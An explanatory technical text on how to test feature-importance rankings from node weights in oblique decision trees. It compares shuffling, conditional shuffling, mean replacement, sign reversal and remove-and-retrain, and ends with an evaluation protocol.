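A shuffling test first measures the tree's accuracy on labelled examples that were not used in training. It then randomly shuffles one feature's values across those examples, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures the same tree's accuracy again. The drop in accuracy shows how much this particular tree relies on the feature. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, recommends repeating the shuffle several times because each one is random.

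Shuffling x₂ changes the node's sum to s + d − d′, where d′ is the disturbance from another input. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The correlation between s and the new sum is 1/√3, so the node is right 69.6% of the time.

For a single weighted sum, the result of shuffling follows directly from the weights. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that shuffling feature j in a linear regression raises the average squared error on the training data by

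2 · wⱼ² · (variance of feature j)

This holds however strongly the features are correlated, so shuffling ranks the features of a linear model in the same order as weight times spread. The average squared change in a node's sum follows the same formula, so using it to check that node's ranking by weight times spread always produces agreement.

In a whole tree, the shuffling test may or may not agree with the weight ranking, because its result also depends on the gates, the routing and the leaves. In the example tree, shuffling feature 3 can't change the output by more than 0.02, so the test would contradict the ranking by absolute weights, which puts that feature first.

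### Inputs that could not exist

Shuffling a feature also breaks its connection with the other features. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling makes it classify pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. Training does not ensure that a tree's answers for such inputs are sensible.

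Shuffling a feature can produce inputs that are logically possible but unrealistic. Two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9 differ by more than two standard deviations in fewer than one input in 100,000. Shuffling one of them raises this to about 16% of inputs.

Hooker and Mentch tested shuffling in a simulation with ten features and a known formula. Five features, x₁ to x₅, had a true coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked both above x₃, x₄ and x₅ for the forests and networks, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking was still correct for the linear models.

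To find out why, they trained forests on two correlated features, of which only the first affected the outcome. The forests' predictions followed the first feature where there were training data. There were no data where one feature was high and the other low, so each tree based its predictions there on training examples some distance away, and the predictions also varied with the second feature. Shuffling creates many such inputs, so it gave the irrelevant feature too much importance.

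Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in the Boston housing data. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of only 84, the variance of the prices. When they shuffled in a way that kept the combinations of features realistic, the increase was only 0.72, and ZN was no longer the top feature.

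The random forest was much less affected, probably because its leaves predict averages of training prices, which keeps its predictions within the range of those prices even when the input is absurd. A soft tree with fixed leaf distributions has the same protection, since its output always lies between the values at its leaves, but a tree with linear formulas at its leaves does not.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that when a model uses two strongly correlated features, the shuffling score of each need not approach zero as the correlation approaches 1. The paper treats this as a defect, since either feature could replace the other. But if a trained tree adds up two near-copies of a temperature reading, corrupting one of them spoils its predictions, so the score accurately reflects a risk to a hospital that uses this tree. The score is misleading only if someone reads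 it as how much worse predictions would be without that reading altogether.

### Shuffling among similar inputs

The usual remedy is to shuffle a feature only among inputs that resemble one another in the other features. For example, one can group patients by age band and sex, then shuffle blood pressure within each group. The fall in accuracy measures how much the tree relies on information in blood pressure that age and sex don't already provide. *xplainfi* also covers an intermediate version, in which the analyst chooses which other features to hold fixed.

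Borgonovo and colleagues avoid groups by using prediction errors:

1. Convert every feature to a bell-shaped scale, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others.
3. Shuffle the errors of these predictions between inputs.
4. Add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale.

A patient's new blood pressure is then plausible for that patient's age and sex. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new inputs follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal.

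The cost is that correlated features get low scores. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that restricted shuffling can substantially underestimate their importance. In a linear model, by Hooker and Mentch's calculation, the score is

2 · wⱼ² · (variance of feature j that the other features can't predict)

When two normal features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance of one is left once the other is known. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correct score of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9, even though its coefficient stays at 1. An exact copy of another feature scores 0, so the test ranks it last even if the tree uses it at every node.

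Restricted shuffling also becomes harder as the number of features grows. Dividing each of ten features into three bands gives 59,049 possible groups, most of them empty. The groups must therefore be broad, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* notes that the shuffled inputs may then be unrealistic again. Methods that model the features instead of grouping the inputs can disagree. For ZN in the Boston data, the method with shuffled errors gave a score of 0.72, while a second method by the same researchers, which generates artificial stand-ins (knockoffs) for the feature, gave 54.

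Restricted shuffling isn't always the milder test. For the suppressor, it lowers the node's accuracy to 67%, compared with 70% for ordinary shuffling. But restricted shuffling is milder when measured by the average squared error between the node's sum and the true signal s, which is 1 after restricted shuffling and 2 after ordinary shuffling. Analysts who compare the two tests should therefore use one measure of error throughout and state which.

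### Averages and reversed signs

Replacing a feature with its mean requires no random numbers. The feature is set to its training-data mean in every test input, and accuracy is measured again. For standardised features the mean is 0, so this is the same as setting the feature's weights to zero at every node. The new accuracy shows how well the trained tree works without information from that feature.

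Setting weights to zero also has the advantage of working at a single node. If a feature ranks highly because of its weight at the root, an analyst can set that weight to zero, leave the feature's other weights unchanged, and see whether accuracy falls. Shuffling the feature's values cannot test one node in isolation.

Replacing a feature with its mean can give misleading results when a node depends mainly on that feature. If the root sends patients right when their age is more than 0.1 standard deviations above the mean, giving everyone the mean age sends them all left. The test then measures how well the left half of the tree classifies the whole population. Shuffling the ages would at least preserve the proportion of patients sent each way. The mean may also be a value that no patient has, such as 0.01 for a feature that is 1 if the patient has had a stroke and 0 otherwise.

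Jaeger, Welden and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated and Interpretable Oblique Random Survival Forests*, proposed reversing the signs of a feature's weights instead. One changes every weight on the feature from w to −w, leaves the data alone, and measures the fall in accuracy. They suspected that shuffling would be too weak for oblique trees, because the other features in a weighted sum can keep the decision where it was. If a feature has mean 0, the typical change in a node's sum, measured as the root of the average squared change, confirms that reversal is stronger:

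| Test | Typical change in the node's sum |
|---|---|
| Replace with the mean | 1 × absolute weight × standard deviation |
| Shuffle | 1.41 × absolute weight × standard deviation |
| Reverse the sign | 2 × absolute weight × standard deviation |

This also explains why the accuracies for x₂ were 75%, 70% and 65%.

Reversing signs gives the same result every time, so it only needs to be done once. As Jaeger and colleagues also point out, it adds no impossible combinations to the data, such as a patient recorded as not having diabetes but with a diabetic blood sugar level. But the trees can still calculate as if they had been given such combinations. For a feature with mean 0, reversing its weights at every node is the same as reversing its values in every input. If that feature has a correlation of 0.9 with another, the trees give the answers they would give if the correlation were −0.9, whereas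 shuffling the feature only reduces the correlation to 0.

The test also depends on where each feature's zero is. In euros and years, the credit node was 0.0002 × balance + 0.05 × age − 4.1 > 0. Reversing the sign of either weight makes the sum negative for practically every applicant, so balance and age get almost the same score. This doesn't happen with standardised features, because they have mean 0, so reversing a weight leaves the average sum unchanged. Features should therefore have mean 0 before the test.

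### Which method finds the relevant features?

Jaeger and colleagues tested sign reversal on simulated data in which they knew the relevant features. Their models were survival forests, which combine many trees to predict the time until an event such as death. They simulated five kinds of feature, with 15 of each:

- features with no relationship to the outcome
- features with a linear effect
- features with a non-linear effect
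- features that affected the outcome only as part of a weighted sum
- features whose effect depended on another feature

The tests used 500, 1,000 or 2,500 observations and limited the correlations between features to 0, 0.15 or 0.3. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Method, applied to an oblique forest | Chance of ranking a relevant feature higher |
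|---|---|
| Reversing signs | 75.9% |
| Counting significant coefficients, as proposed by Menze and colleagues | 73.9% |
| Shuffling | 73.2% |

The comparison also included shuffling in ordinary forests and SHAP values for boosted trees, which both did worse than these three. Reversing signs won 26 of 36 comparisons, which covered four kinds of relevant feature in each of nine settings. On average it was best for every kind except features whose effect depended on another feature. The count took a median of 2.9 seconds, against about 20 for each of the other two.

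The study did not test ranking features by their largest weights, so it provides no evidence for or against that method. The results might be similar, since reversing the sign of a larger weight is more likely to change a prediction, but this is untested. The correlations also stopped at 0.3, so the study doesn't show how the methods compare when features are strongly correlated. Hooker and Mentch found that weak correlations can make shuffling overrate features in small samples, but that this effect disappears with more data.

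A method scores well by identifying the features that affect the outcome, which aren't always the features the forest uses. If a forest doesn't use a relevant feature, a method that correctly ranks that feature low gets a lower score.

### Removing a feature and training again

The remaining tests train a new model. One test deletes the feature from the training and test data, or replaces it with a constant in both, then trains again from new random starting weights with the same settings. Comparing the two models' test accuracy shows whether a model of this kind can do as well without the feature. The accuracy without the feature comes from the new model, so the comparison reveals little about how the original tree works.

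The best-known version is remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to compare methods that rank the pixels of an image. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels in every image with the average colour, trained a new network on the altered images, and repeated the training five times. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster as the share of replaced pixels rises from 10% to 90%.

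To show why retraining matters, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The accuracy of the existing network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information. They also found that many popular ranking methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

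Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four contained information about the class. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, as a terrible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until they began removing the four informative features. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly gives a terrible ranking a good score.

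However, all 16 features contained the same disturbance, so the 12 were suppressors. The original model could use them to cancel the disturbance, just as the node with two sensors uses x₂, so removing them damaged it. After retraining, the new model could cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features. The test without retraining correctly showed that the first model relied on the 12, and retraining showed that a model can manage without them.

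### The intrusion-detection case

A 2026 study shows how easily a model can replace its top-ranked feature. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, trained several classifiers to detect attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 features of the network traffic. In XGBoost's built-in ranking, a feature called Number was far ahead of the rest. Tolay removed it and trained again on the same five million examples. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks detected, changed as follows:

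| Model and test set | With Number | Without Number |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, natural mix of traffic | 0.985597 | 0.985574 |
| XGBoost, half attacks | 0.983653 | 0.983625 |
| Single tree, natural mix | 0.985424 | 0.984974 |
| Single tree, half attacks | 0.981056 | 0.981313 |

For XGBoost on the natural mix, a fall of 0.00002 is roughly 130 more errors in 3.1 million cases. The single tree even did slightly better on the balanced test without Number, and it produced fewer false alarms.

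Number was informative. Its median was 10 in normal traffic and 100 in attacks, and the gap Tolay reports between the two distributions implies that a single threshold on Number would classify about 97% of a balanced test set correctly. But a single threshold on the HTTPS feature would classify 93% correctly, and several other features come close to that. The new model lost almost no performance because so many other features could substitute for Number.

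Tolay concludes that XGBoost's performance doesn't depend on Number alone and that built-in importance doesn't make a feature indispensable. Both conclusions follow from the results. However, Tolay reports no test that disturbed Number while keeping the original model fixed, so that model may still have used Number. The trees in this study test one feature per node, so they have no node weights to rank. The results are therefore a reason for caution about importance rankings in general, but not direct evidence about oblique trees.

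Sparse oblique trees need extra care because training can give one copy of a duplicated feature all the weight and the other none. Removing the first copy and retraining would then bring the second into use. For models that select features, Hooker and colleagues recommend that, before retraining, one mask the inputs the original model ignored, so that the new model can't use them either.

### Can a retraining score be trusted?

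One objection to ROAR is that it removes different pixels from each image, so the shape of the gap may reveal the class, as a bird-shaped gap would. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes an alternative called ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy estimates so that the new network can't detect where they were. The problem affects rankings for individual inputs, such as the path explanations of Ding and colleagues, but not a single ranking for a whole tree, because a test of that ranking deletes the same features from every input.

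Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise a more basic objection, that the test can favor a method that ignores the model over one that describes it correctly. In their example, the features are two fair coins and the class depends only on the first. Suppose an explanation method selects the first coin for half the models and the second for the other half, correctly reflecting a difference between them. Deleting the selected coin removes the information about the class only half the time. Deleting the first coin removes it every time, so a rule that always selects that coin scores better, even though it reveals nothing about any model.

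Their experiments on images show the same effect. Blurring a pixel ranking can't add information about the network, yet one type of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76. A second type improved them in 76 and 78. They trace this to the shape of the deleted area. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after deleting half the pixels at random but 28% after deleting one random rectangle of the same size, because scattered pixels have neighbours that show nearly the same thing.

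Tables of clinical or financial data have related columns, which can skew a deletion test. A ranking that happens to place all the blood-sugar measurements together at the top will probably do well, because the test then removes a whole source of information at once. A ranking that spreads them out may do badly even if it describes the tree more accurately.

### Removing correlated features together

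For features that can replace one another, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling them together and then retraining the model. Suppose a linear regression has weights of 1.5 on each of two identical temperature readings and 2 on an unrelated feature, and all three features have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how much the average squared error rises.

| Test | One copy | Both copies | Unrelated feature |
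|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 4.5 | 18 | 8 |
| Remove and train again | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Either copy looks less important than the unrelated feature when tested alone, but the two copies tested together are more than twice as important. No combination of the single-feature scores would reveal this unless we knew how the features are related. Both copies must be shuffled into the same random order, because shuffling them separately would produce patients with two different temperatures and a score of 13.5.

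The main difficulty is choosing which groups of features to remove. Tolay's 39 features form 741 pairs and far more groups of three or more. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which predicts students' answers, removes its 13 features by theme, for example all those about question difficulty. If a ranking puts difficulty first, removing that theme should cause the largest loss. Features without obvious themes can be grouped by correlation instead.

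Testing a group of features jointly can hide what each member contributes. Sensor x₂ raises accuracy from 75% to 100% when x₁ is present. But removing both sensors leaves an accuracy of 50%, the same as removing only x₁, which could make x₂ look superfluous. Testing a group both as a whole and one member at a time avoids this mistake.

Another approach is to delete features in stages. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) removes the top-ranked words, retrains the model, ranks the remaining words using the new model, and repeats. If the new model relies on a substitute for a removed word, the next round can remove that too. But each round uses a new ranking, so this tests the ranking method rather than one particular ranking.

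### A protocol for node weights

These tests suit different questions, so a useful protocol combines several of them:

1. Fix the ranking before testing it. Write down the full recipe, the measure of accuracy and the groups of related features. Someone who tries six recipes and reports the one that passes has tested very little.

2. Use held-out data. Train the tree and compute the ranking on one part of the data, and run the tests on another. A tree may rely on a feature that helped only with the training examples, and a test on those examples would make it look useful. Accuracy must also have room to fall. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies remove-and-retrain to credit-card data on which its model was right 77.4% of the time, but about 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone does as well. AUC is a better measure there.

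3. Delete features from the top, from the bottom and at random. Replace 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the features with their training means, first in the fixed tree and then with retraining. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than with random deletion when one starts from the top, and more slowly when one starts from the bottom. *Local MDI+* (2025) uses a version of deletion from the bottom, keeping only the top features of each input and retraining. Use many random orders, because a single one may be lucky. Add a ranking by each feature's association with the class, which doesn't use the tree at all. If it does equally well, the test has not shown that the node weights reveal anything specific to the tree.

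4. Compare the ranks. Shuffle each feature separately, rank the features by the loss, and compare this order with the weight-based ranking. Report both the rank correlation and the number of features that the two top fives share. Large disagreements are worth tracing to their cause, such as a node that few inputs reach or two leaves with nearly the same prediction.

5. Repeat everything over several random seeds. Train a new tree each time, rank its features and test that ranking on that tree. Report the spread between trees separately from the spread between shuffles. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) found that rankings were more consistent across data splits when the importance came from a combined model instead of an average of separate importance scores. That is useful for studying the data, but the result describes the combined model and not any one tree in it.

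6. Include synthetic data with known answers. *TabOmics* (2026) generates tables with 200 to 30,000 features, of which three, five or seven are informative, and measures how often an informative feature ranks above a noise feature. Its tables contain no redundant features, so they are an easy case. A test for node weights should add near-copies, a rare yes/no feature and a suppressor. Decide beforehand where the suppressor belongs: high in a ranking of reliance, low in a ranking of association.

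If a ranking passes the deletion test in the fixed tree but not after retraining, the tree relies on the top-ranked features, but other features can replace them. A bank can accept such a ranking if it only wants to know what its current tree uses, but if it wants to stop collecting some of the data, it needs the retraining results, including those for whole groups of related features. If deleting the top-ranked features from the fixed tree does no more damage than deleting random ones, the ranking fails to identify what that tree relies on, even if those features look sensible.
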